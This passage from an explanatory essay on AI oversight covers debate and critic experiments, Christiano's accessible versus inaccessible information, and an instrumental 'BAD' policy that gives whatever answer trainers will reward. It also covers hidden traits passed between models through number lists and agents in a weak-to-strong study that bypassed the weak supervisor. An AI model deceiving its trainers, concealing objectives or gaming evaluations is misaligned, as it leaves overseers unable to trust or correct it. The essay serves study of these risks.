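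The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one through a procedure that would need the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces something similar. The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Three of its authors found the error, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

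### Critics of code

Researchers can test a critic by planting flaws they know about. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and then ranked critiques of the altered code. They also recorded whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it contained nitpicks or hallucinated bugs, meaning faults the code didn't have. The researchers asked about these separately because a critique might describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, or make no errors but mention only trivial faults.

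Invented flaws do more damage when real ones are rare. Suppose 5% of programs have a security hole, and a critic reports 80% of the holes but invents a hole in 10% of the sound programs. About 70% of its reports are then false. An overseer who can check each report in minutes loses only some time, but one who has to take the critic's word will reject more than twice as many good programs as bad ones.

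The contractors knew about the bugs because they had written them. This makes it possible to score the critics, but it also means that a person could understand the planted bugs. The method can't measure how well a critic exposes flaws that people wouldn't recognise.

### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created the knowledge gap by hiding a text from the judge. They used multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories, most of them several thousand words long, and gave the judge the question and two possible answers. Two AI debaters who had read the story each argued for a different answer over three rounds, in at most 900 words total. A tool marked each quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only the marked quotations.

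For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI consultant that had read the story and argued for the wrong answer half the time. Others had no help.

| How the judge answered | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| With no help | 48% | 60% |
| With one adviser | 54% | 78% |
| After a debate | 76% | 88% |

AI judges who could read the story were right 92.5% of the time, and people who could read it were right about 89% of the time on similar questions in an earlier study. Debate brought the human judges close to this accuracy. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having each write up to 16 versions of an argument and submit the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, because persuasive skill helped the side with the correct answer more. They became less accurate as lone advisers grew more persuasive.

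The comparison with a lone adviser may make debate look better than it would in practice, because a real AI adviser would usually be right more than half the time. If it were right 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed with it would do better than the judges in the table but catch none of its mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) therefore studies what it calls open consultancy, where the AI chooses which answer to argue for, and cites other researchers' criticism of the usual comparison.

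Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with a lone AI adviser. In some tasks, the judge couldn't see a text that the AI could. In others, which covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, the judge was a weaker model but nothing was hidden. When the researchers assigned the sides, debate beat the lone adviser on every task. It also beat judges who answered without help when there was a hidden text, but the results were mixed when there wasn't. When the AI could choose its side, debate still had an advantage, since it convinced judges of the wrong answer less often than the lone adviser did.

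### Gaps that nobody can close with a quotation

The stories are an easy case for a critic. The passage that settles the question is usually short, the critic can find it, and the tool proves that the quotation is genuine, so quoting it works much like giving the title of a copied book. Khan and colleagues also used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. They acknowledged that future models may be stronger than their supervisors in ways other than having more information.

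Both debaters had also read the whole story, so the critic knew everything about it that its opponent knew. In informed oversight, the agent may know something the critic doesn't, such as the source it copied or the planted shortcut it used. An experiment closer to this problem would give one debater the whole story and the other only part of it.

Later studies have tested other gaps between overseer and AI. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge factual claims about COVID-19, where the obstacle was partly their existing beliefs. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges given similar personas were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people.

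*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also recorded what judges believed beforehand, on a task its human judges found hard because they lacked expertise. The people improved, but the weaker AI judges didn't. The two studies used different tasks and judges, so they don't directly contradict each other, but developers can't assume that an AI judge will benefit from a debate just because people do. This matters for training because people could score only a small share of the debates. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that weak AI judges may be too poor at following arguments to give a reliable training signal.

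More encouragingly, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate can help a weak judge who already sees the problem and the proposed answer. The paper also cites a study of four oversight games, including debate and the detection of backdoors in code. Debate worked best at any skill gap between overseer and AI, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

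Debate also relies on at least one side holding a true belief. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied questions with no agreed correct answer and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they believed. If the same holds for factual questions, debate favours the truth when the models' beliefs are correct. But if both debaters come from the same model and share a false belief, such as that an unsafe library function is safe, the debater assigned the true answer will argue it less convincingly.

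## Accessible and inaccessible information

A critic can help only with flaws that the overseer can confirm once someone points them out. In June 2020 Christiano turned to knowledge that a model uses but that an overseer could not check, however much help it had.

### Checking and transfer

Christiano defined accessible information as the smallest set of information closed under two mechanisms, direct checking and transfer. The set starts with what the overseer can check unaided. Direct checking adds whatever the overseer can check with the help of what is already in the set, and transfer adds whatever a model trained on the set will also report correctly. These steps repeat until neither adds anything, and any information still outside the set is inaccessible.

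The overseer can check a forecast of what Alice will say by waiting to hear her. Randomised experiments allow rough checks of what she would do under other conditions, but only ones that somebody can create. Information can be more or less checkable, and Christiano suggested counting it as checkable if the trainers can test it even once during training.

Transfer occurs when the simplest model that answers the checkable questions also gets some others right. Suppose developers train a model to predict events over the next minute, hour and day. If the simplest model that does this is an accurate physical simulation, it may also predict events over the next year. Christiano said he didn't know whether long-term predictions are accessible in this way.

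He later gave a more formal version, which he called less correct. In this version, a question is a function $f$ whose value $f(w)$ is the true answer in the actual world $w$, and $R(f)$ is an encoding of the question, such as its wording. Another question $f^*$ is accessible by transfer if, for some code $r^*$, the simplest function that maps $R(f)$ to $f(w)$ for every accessible $f$ also maps $r^*$ to $f^*(w)$.

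Christiano illustrated the definition with pairs of questions. "What will Alice say?" is accessible, while "What is Alice thinking?" probably isn't, because nobody can directly observe what she thinks, and predicting her words wouldn't lead a model to describe her thoughts. People can read their bank statement but may not be able to find out how much money they really have. Spending £100 shows that the account held at least £100, but not who else could empty it tomorrow.

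Another pair contrasts whether a machine will break tomorrow with whether one of its components has damage that is hard to observe. If engineers can cut open a few components during training, a model might learn from those to report damage in the rest. The same fact can therefore be accessible to one team and inaccessible to another with poorer tools. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a historical example of tools changing what people can check. Astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that another planet existed, but nobody could observe it as a planet until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at Neptune in September 1846. His observation also corrected the planet's calculated position by one degree.

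Information that an agent keeps secret can still be accessible. If the agent copied a book, for example, the overseer can check the title once somebody names it. Information can also be accessible when checking all of it would take too much work. Nobody will compare all 44,850 pairs of clauses in a contract, but a lawyer can judge any one pair, and developers can train a model on the pairs that lawyers have judged. Facts that nobody knows, such as how many birds crossed a certain field on a certain day in 1400, are inaccessible, but no model can use them, and Christiano was concerned with what a model does know and use.

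### Why models acquire knowledge they don't report

A model that predicts what Alice will say does better if it represents her mood and plans, because these are among the causes of what she says. Training therefore favors this representation. To describe Alice's thoughts, the model would also need machinery to translate the representation into words, which it doesn't need for predicting what she says. Without this translation step, which Christiano called the "last mile", the model can't tell us what Alice is thinking, even though it has done almost all the work of answering that question.

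Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions far into the future. They would like it to explain how the planets move, but they don't know the law of gravity, so they can't check its explanation against the right one. They can reward only accurate predictions and explanations that seem short and plausible, and such explanations may be false.

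A reader fairly objected that the model in this example need not have discovered Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted movements in the sky without them. Good predictions show that a model has learned something useful but not which theory it has learned, so the overseer often won't know what there is to ask about.

Christiano worried less about scientific theories than about intuitions, because theories are usually simple enough for people to examine. Someone who feels that one tower of cards is more stable than another may be able to justify the feeling only by saying that such feelings have been right before. A large neural network is more like an intuition than a theory. But Christiano thought linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though running it is much easier than choosing the formula by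 hand.

### Three models

Christiano compared three models that share the same knowledge of the world.

- M reports only accessible facts. It predicts what Alice will say, but it can't tell anyone whether she is happy.
- M\* is the intended policy. It uses the same knowledge as M, and it also translates what it believes about Alice into words.
- BAD is the instrumental policy. It replaces each question with another one, namely which answer will score best with the people training it.

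Suppose all three have inferred from video recordings that someone is blackmailing Alice, while the trainers see only that she looks cheerful on her way to work.

| Question | M | M\* | BAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Alice take the train home tonight? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is someone blackmailing Alice? | No useful answer | Yes | No |

Trainers can easily distinguish M from M\*, because M neither reports Alice's situation nor makes up a believable story about it. They might therefore reward correct answers to questions they can check, and consistent and plausible answers to the rest. BAD also passes this test, because the trainers compute each answer's score, which makes the score accessible, and a model that predicts accessible facts can predict it too. BAD tells the truth whenever the trainers can check, because that scores best.

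BAD needs to understand its trainers, so a weak version of it would perform poorly. Christiano expected BAD to score at least as well as M\* by the time M reached roughly human level.

### The argument from simplicity

If M\* and BAD score equally well, training has to choose between them on other grounds, and one candidate is simplicity. Suppose it takes $K$ bits to describe M. M\* needs $t$ more bits for its translation machinery, and BAD needs $s$ more bits for its substitution. A simplicity prior gives a model that takes $n$ bits a starting probability proportional to $2^{-n}$, so

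$$\frac{\Pr(\text{BAD})}{\Pr(M^*)} = \frac{2^{-(K+s)}}{2^{-(K+t)}} = 2^{\,t-s}.$$

If $s$ is smaller than $t$, the prior favours BAD. Christiano gave two reasons to expect $s < t$ in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). A good model of the world already includes people writing the training answers, so BAD needs little more than a pointer to that part of the model. M\* needs rules that connect its internal concepts to natural language, and specifying what a language means takes a lot of information.

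He used illustrative figures of a trillion bits for the world model, 10,000 for the translation and 1,000 for the pointer. With these figures, the descriptions differ in length by less than one part in a hundred million, but BAD is $2^{9000}$ times as likely under the prior.

Data can normally overcome a prior. Suppose each model gives 99% probability to the answer it favours on a yes-or-no question. Whenever the trainers record an answer that M\* favours and BAD doesn't, the odds shift towards M\* by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. Around 1,360 such answers would cancel the 9,000 bits. But BAD favours the answer it predicts the trainers will record, so if its predictions are good, there will be almost no such answers. When the trainers make a mistake that BAD predicts, the odds shift towards BAD by the same factor. Christiano concluded that trainers who keep collecting answers, and have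 no clever way of handling their occasional mistakes, will end up with the instrumental model however strongly the learning method favoured the intended one.

The size of $t$ is the least certain part of the argument. Christiano said it was unclear whether a simpler translation exists, and real networks don't learn by choosing the shortest description. A preference for models that compute less might favour honesty, because BAD computes both what is true and what to say. But simply replacing the preference for simplicity with this one would probably make the models less capable.

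### Christiano's attempted repair

In the same 2021 post, Christiano tried to make the translation save at least as many bits as it takes to specify. His learner has one world model and two output heads, one that gives the true answer and one that predicts the human's answer. The learner first specifies half of the world model and both heads, which takes $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits, where $N$, the length of the world model, is a trillion bits. The first half leaves out how people answer questions. The learner then fills in the second half on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answered correctly.

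This condition is hard to satisfy. If a randomly chosen model of human beings uses language correctly with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$, then requiring agreement provides 10,000 bits that the learner would otherwise have to find in the data. The second half then takes $N/2 - 10{,}000$ bits, which brings the total to $N + 1{,}000$, the same as for BAD.

That only removes the true-answer head's disadvantage. To favour that head, Christiano proposed adding questions that people get wrong when they answer quickly, with labels from a slower process that could use camera footage, many people and other AI systems. A head that predicts quick human answers would then fit the data badly, but one that predicts the slower process would still fit, so the proposal depends on that process being harder to model. If modelling it takes 2,000 bits, the true-answer head is favoured.

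Christiano described these assumptions as "somewhat-heroic" and expected few of the details to last. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by a collaborator on these ideas, identifies many problems with the proposal and patches some of them.

### What feedback cannot guarantee

Friedl and colleagues proved a version of the claim that checks can't distinguish M\* from BAD. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible score in every situation, and honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. Their evaluation simulator, the counterpart of BAD, gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable.

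If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator. An honest agent loses points on the questions the evaluator gets wrong, so it can't earn the highest score.

They also considered an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and every label is right because the code is easy. An agent that recognises faulty code and an agent that predicts the engineer's label get the same score. The agents behave differently only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce either one, so feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty.

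The theorem gives no estimate of how often the dishonest agent would appear. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal workings, or that favour honest agents for reasons other than their scores. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so their result doesn't address the translation problem that puts M\* at a disadvantage in Christiano's argument.

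### Why amplification and debate stop short

Christiano thought iterated amplification helps an overseer cope with several advantages an agent may have over it, such as speed, size and experience. But he expected the method to eventually encounter inaccessible knowledge that the amplified overseer never produces, which distillation therefore can't pass on.

Suppose a person splits the question of whether Alice resents her employer into parts and gives them to copies of the model. Some parts are about what she has said and done, and the copies answer those well. Others are about what a certain pattern inside the network means. If training has never rewarded a copy for answering such questions correctly, the person receives no answer or an answer chosen to sound right. More copies don't help, because they all learned from the same training signal. In debate, the trainers reward whatever convinces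 the judge. They can find out whether an argument is convincing by asking the judge, so that information is accessible, but whether the argument is correct may not be.

Dai asked for more examples of knowledge that amplification would never produce. Christiano gave the example of people who want an AI to tell them which action would leave them best placed to flourish. The inaccessible fact is how well placed they would be, which depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is and whether somebody is manipulating them. The answers to those questions may depend on features inside a model that only trial and error has validated.

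His reply describes a kind of question but doesn't demonstrate a case of it. People can check parts of some of these questions. For example, an overseer can wait to see whether a predicted attack on a network happens and train a model on attacks that eventually come to light, but undiscovered intrusions provide no such data. Christiano thought this difficulty might be the hard core of alignment and knew of no other approach that did better on it, at least in theory. Declining to use uncheckable knowledge is a disadvantage if AIs that use it can outcompete those that don't.

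### Objections

Hubinger questioned the idea of access by transfer, asking why the simplest model's untested answers should count as accessible when that model might be BAD. Christiano clarified that the answers count only if they are correct. For example, Neptune's weight is accessible if the model transfers to reporting the true weight, but not if it transfers to saying 100 kg.

Hubinger replied that this doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to believe the model. Without a reason to expect correct transfer, such as some strong guarantee, the overseer must treat every transferred answer as suspect, so even a correct one is inaccessible in a sense. Christiano's definition concerns whether the model's answers are right, but the overseer also needs to be able to tell whether they are, and transfer doesn't provide that.

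Flint read Christiano's argument as a general case against building sophisticated systems by machine learning, which searches a large space of possible systems for one that scores well. People design aeroplanes and toothbrushes with a reason for each part, and he wanted AI researchers to rely more on design. Christiano agreed that design has succeeded elsewhere, but said that search was badly outperforming it in AI. He hoped that AI designers might one day close the gap, and meanwhile preferred to prepare for the case in which developers keep using search. Another researcher, who worked on a learning algorithm he could fully understand, pointed out that such a system would still become hard to understand once it had learned from a book. An overseer could therefore understand the algorithm without knowing what the system had learned.

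Rohin Shah, who summarised the idea in the Alignment Newsletter, was more hopeful about transfer. He often thought of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. This assumes that human reasoning still works when continued far beyond the usual length, and he thought it reasonably likely that AI reasoning would transfer in the same way. The danger would then come mainly from an AI that reasons well in pursuit of the wrong goal. BAD is such an AI, since it has all of M\*'s knowledge and uses it to win approval. If Shah is right, the relevant knowledge is less likely to be missing, but developers would still need a way to train M\* instead of BAD.

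### Evidence on transfer

Many researchers share some of Shah's hope. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano reported that a large fraction of the optimists he had talked to expected to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly. The usual plan is to train on questions people can answer reliably and rely on the training to transfer to the others.

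Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested something similar at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, used its imperfect answers to train a much larger one, and compared this student with a copy of the large model trained on correct answers. They measured

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{small model}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{small model}},$$

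where each term is a score on the task and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If the small model scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor. Models trained by weaker supervisors did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to judging an agent's work, and usually recovered about 10%.

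The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. When a student and its supervisor differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to copy the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which is some evidence against a steady drift towards BAD.

Burns and colleagues warned that both results could be misleading about future systems. Their student models may have had no ready-made representation of how a small model errs, whereas a superhuman model will probably have a good representation of how people err, which would make people easier to imitate. The students had also been trained on human writing about the skills being tested, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to elicit. In Christiano's terms, future systems may need a shorter pointer to the supervisor and a longer translation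 than these students did.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports part of this explanation. In its mathematical model, training on weak labels brings out features that the strong model learned in earlier training, so the strong model can surpass its supervisor. But this mechanism gives less reason for hope when a model has learned a fact in a form that no human text describes.

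Later researchers recovered much more of the gap in one setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a very small language model to supervise a larger one with four billion weights. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000.

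The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers. No such server exists for inaccessible information. The experiment therefore shows that good training methods exist for this gap, but not that anyone could find them when nobody knows the answers. Some agents also bypassed the weak supervisor. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

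Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, tasks the agents hadn't used to develop it. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out the larger model's opinions poorly, and they tried only one simple method.

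*Trust Functions* (2026) also starts from the remaining performance gap between student models trained by weak supervisors and models trained on correct answers. It proposes learning when to trust the supervisor, and cites evidence that a network's internal activity can reflect the correct answer even when its output is wrong. Christiano described this situation, in which a model has knowledge it doesn't report.

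Honesty learned on questions where trainers can check the answers may transfer to questions where they normally can't. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit their mistakes, and this honesty carried over to settings far from the training examples, including questions about hidden objectives. But the researchers had given the models these objectives in written instructions, along with strong orders to keep them hidden. They note that the incentive to conceal was weak, and that a model might behave differently if its objective came from training.

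*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's knowledge of its evaluators. Developers train the model under oversight of varying quality so that it learns to take that quality into account, then ask it in deployment to act as if its evaluator were ideal. BAD would then be harmless if it pictured the ideal evaluator correctly, because an evaluator who sees everything rewards the truth. But training includes no such evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate from flawed ones. It might imagine someone who sees everything, or only someone who no longer falls for the tricks that appeared in training.

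## Models that knew what their evaluators could not check

Researchers have documented several models that used knowledge their evaluators lacked. The best-studied cases come from medical imaging, chess, mathematics, and number lists that one language model wrote to train another. Little of this knowledge is inaccessible in Christiano's sense, because an evaluator can check some of it by doing more work and some by waiting for a result, such as who wins a game.

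### Sex and race in medical images

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. According to a review, *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, the network estimated patients' ages with an average error of at most 3.3 years. It also distinguished men from women with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97, which means that, given one random man's photograph and one random woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Doctors don't normally read a patient's sex from a retina, so an evaluator would have needed the patient's file to check the answer.

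Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists widely assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from a scan. On chest X-rays from a different collection than the one they were trained on, the networks scored AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98.

The researchers then looked for the features the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Removing the information about bone density made almost no difference. In most cases, the networks did nearly as well with one-ninth of the image as with all of it. They even kept their performance on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. The AUC fell to 0.75, however, when the training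 data had an equal distribution of diseases. Gichoya and colleagues couldn't isolate any feature that explained the result.

Networks may sometimes predict race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a later paper, reports experiments that suggest this happened in networks tested on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Their race predictions were less accurate and carried over badly to other institutions. This doesn't explain the X-ray result, because the images are different and the X-ray models did carry over.

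An overseer would worry most about a network that uses such knowledge without being asked to. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, trained networks on retinal photographs from 3,000 people in Qatar and found that age and sex both affected predictions of risk factors such as blood pressure. A network scored only on blood pressure can therefore be relying partly on the patient's sex. Gichoya and colleagues suspect something similar of diagnostic models, which in earlier research wrongly called Black and female patients healthy more often than White and male ones. They didn't trace any wrong diagnosis to a model recognising race, so the link is plausible but unproven.

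Sex and reported race were accessible from the start, because the researchers trained the networks on hospital records that contained them. The visual cue in the X-rays is harder to classify, but "unexplained" fits it better than "inaccessible". Anyone who proposes a cue can test it by removing it from the images, as Gichoya and colleagues did many times, so the difficulty so far has been thinking of the right one. There may also be no cue to name, if the network adds up thousands of faint differences.

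### Chess concepts without a description

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts out of its network. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so its network may also hold useful ideas that no human player has had.

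Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such ideas and teach them to grandmasters. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. (A gap of that size means the stronger version should take about 61% of the points.) For each position they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse line it had considered. A concept was a direction $v$ in the network's internal numbers that was stronger along the chosen line:

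$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every move } t \le T.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity after $t$ moves of the worse one. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, sets most of the entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

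This produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and artifacts of a single position, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves for a concept, trained it on a few examples, and tested whether it could apply the concept to new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, they kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from grandmasters' games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest. At these rates, fewer than 20 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

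Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then solved puzzles built on 13 of the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The sample is tiny, and no comparison group studied ordinary puzzles. Schut and colleagues accept that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for odd moves, although players at this level do that anyway. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program.

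In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This trade normally loses, but here it leaves White better because the pawn on h6 exposes the black king.

A person can follow that line once somebody points it out, but it's much harder to say what connects it with the concept's other puzzles. The method gives no written description of the concept, and Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what makes the examples one concept for AlphaZero. The grandmasters studied the examples and seem to have learned something that nobody has managed to write down.

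An evaluator can check AlphaZero's judgement of a move by its outcome, because a computer can quickly play thousands of games from the same position. The knowledge that a move is good is therefore accessible, even when a grandmaster would reject the move. Most of the decisions that worried Christiano are harder to replay.

### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only correctly formatted numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on it. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now often chose cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect is reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also appears in two smaller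 open-weight models. Other traits, including misaligned behaviour, can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

The researchers knew the trait because they had written the instruction. Someone with only the numbers would not have learned it by reading them, and Cloud and colleagues found that language models couldn't infer the animal that way either.

Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a particular digit from 10% to 11% at certain points. No reader could notice that in one sequence. But if 10,000 answers contain ten such points each, the combined evidence gives odds of more than $10^{23}$ to 1 that the instruction was there. To use that evidence, an evaluator needs to know how likely the model was to write each digit with and without the instruction, which only someone who can run the model knows.

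Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, turned this into a way of reading the trait. Let $s^*$ be the instruction the teacher received and $s$ any other instruction. The average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the teacher's answers to queries $x$ when given $s$, is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)\big].$$

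The first term is the randomness in the teacher's own answers, which doesn't depend on $s$. The second measures how far the model's answers under $s$ differ from the teacher's, and it is zero when $s = s^*$. Under mild conditions it is zero for no other instruction, so in principle the best-fitting instruction is the true one. The difficulty is searching through every possible text. Their method does it approximately:

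1. It puts 128 lists of adjustable numbers where the instruction would go and tunes them until the model predicts the data as well as possible.
2. It asks the model to repeat its instructions, and the model turns the tuned numbers into sentences.
3. Because the model often falls back on something generic, the method builds the text one sentence at a time. It keeps four partial texts, tries 16 continuations of each, and keeps the four that best predict the data.

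Eighteen of the 20 recovered texts named the right animal. An earlier method built on the same idea got seven right, and seven other methods got none. Some of those seven methods produced gibberish that predicted the data almost as well as the readable texts did, so a text that fits the data well isn't necessarily one an evaluator can read.

The method also identified the animal from data that had barely changed the student. The numbers still contained the information, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the student failed to pick it up because of the usual training method, LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the network's own weights fixed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, but that is hard to reconcile with the stronger effect Hu and colleagues got by training only the table that converts words into vectors.

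The trait was harder to read when the researchers had altered the teacher's internal activity, which left no written instruction to recover. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but selected a generic one that fitted better. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) finds that students imitate their teachers at the level of individual activations rather than meaning. If so, a short text can capture only part of what passes between the models.

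Hu and colleagues also tried a more realistic version. Other researchers had found that they could pass on a trait just by choosing which ordinary human preference judgements to train on. From 740,000 pairs of answers, Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 that together made models sycophantic, and another 25,000 that made them malicious. For almost every model, at least one of three attempts recovered a text from which a second AI could guess the trait. Other attempts failed, including one on the sycophancy data that produced a message from a friend recommending a film.

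An evaluator can check for the hidden trait with extra work, either by training a student and questioning it or by running the recovery method. Questioning a student requires knowing what to ask, but the recovery method doesn't, since anyone can test a proposed text by how well it predicts the data. The trait is therefore accessible, at least when the teacher received it as text. An overseer who relied on reading the training data would still have missed it.

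### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company posed about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians on how to release the manuscripts, but the panel hadn't endorsed the findings.

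The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two relied on it. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification.

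The model may have known less than it seems to have known. Before the company's audit, the manuscript with the wrong sign looked like any other finished paper. A model that writes a convincing proof may know that the statement is true, or it may have made a mistake that nobody has found, and readers can't tell which from the text alone. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, regardless of how convincing the written argument is.

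Even then, a person has to read the statement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, which covers an earlier OpenAI release, explains that Lean guarantees only the statement as written in Lean. If someone translated the original conjecture badly, Lean accepts a proof of a different theorem without reporting an error. Lean also lets authors mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and everything built on that step then passes. The ten main files in the earlier release contained no such gaps.

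As with the Sudoku grid, others can check the proofs, but checking takes time. If an expert needed two working weeks for each family, checking all 372 would take that expert more than 14 years, while the model averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result. Computers can do some of the checking. For a separate claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, OpenAI said its model needed about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

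A proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If Lean accepted that proof, mathematicians would know that the result was true without knowing why, which is close to the grandmasters' situation before anyone had shown them the line with the queen. The truth of a theorem with a written proof isn't inaccessible, and an expert who finds the proof unreadable can ask for a better explanation and check that too.

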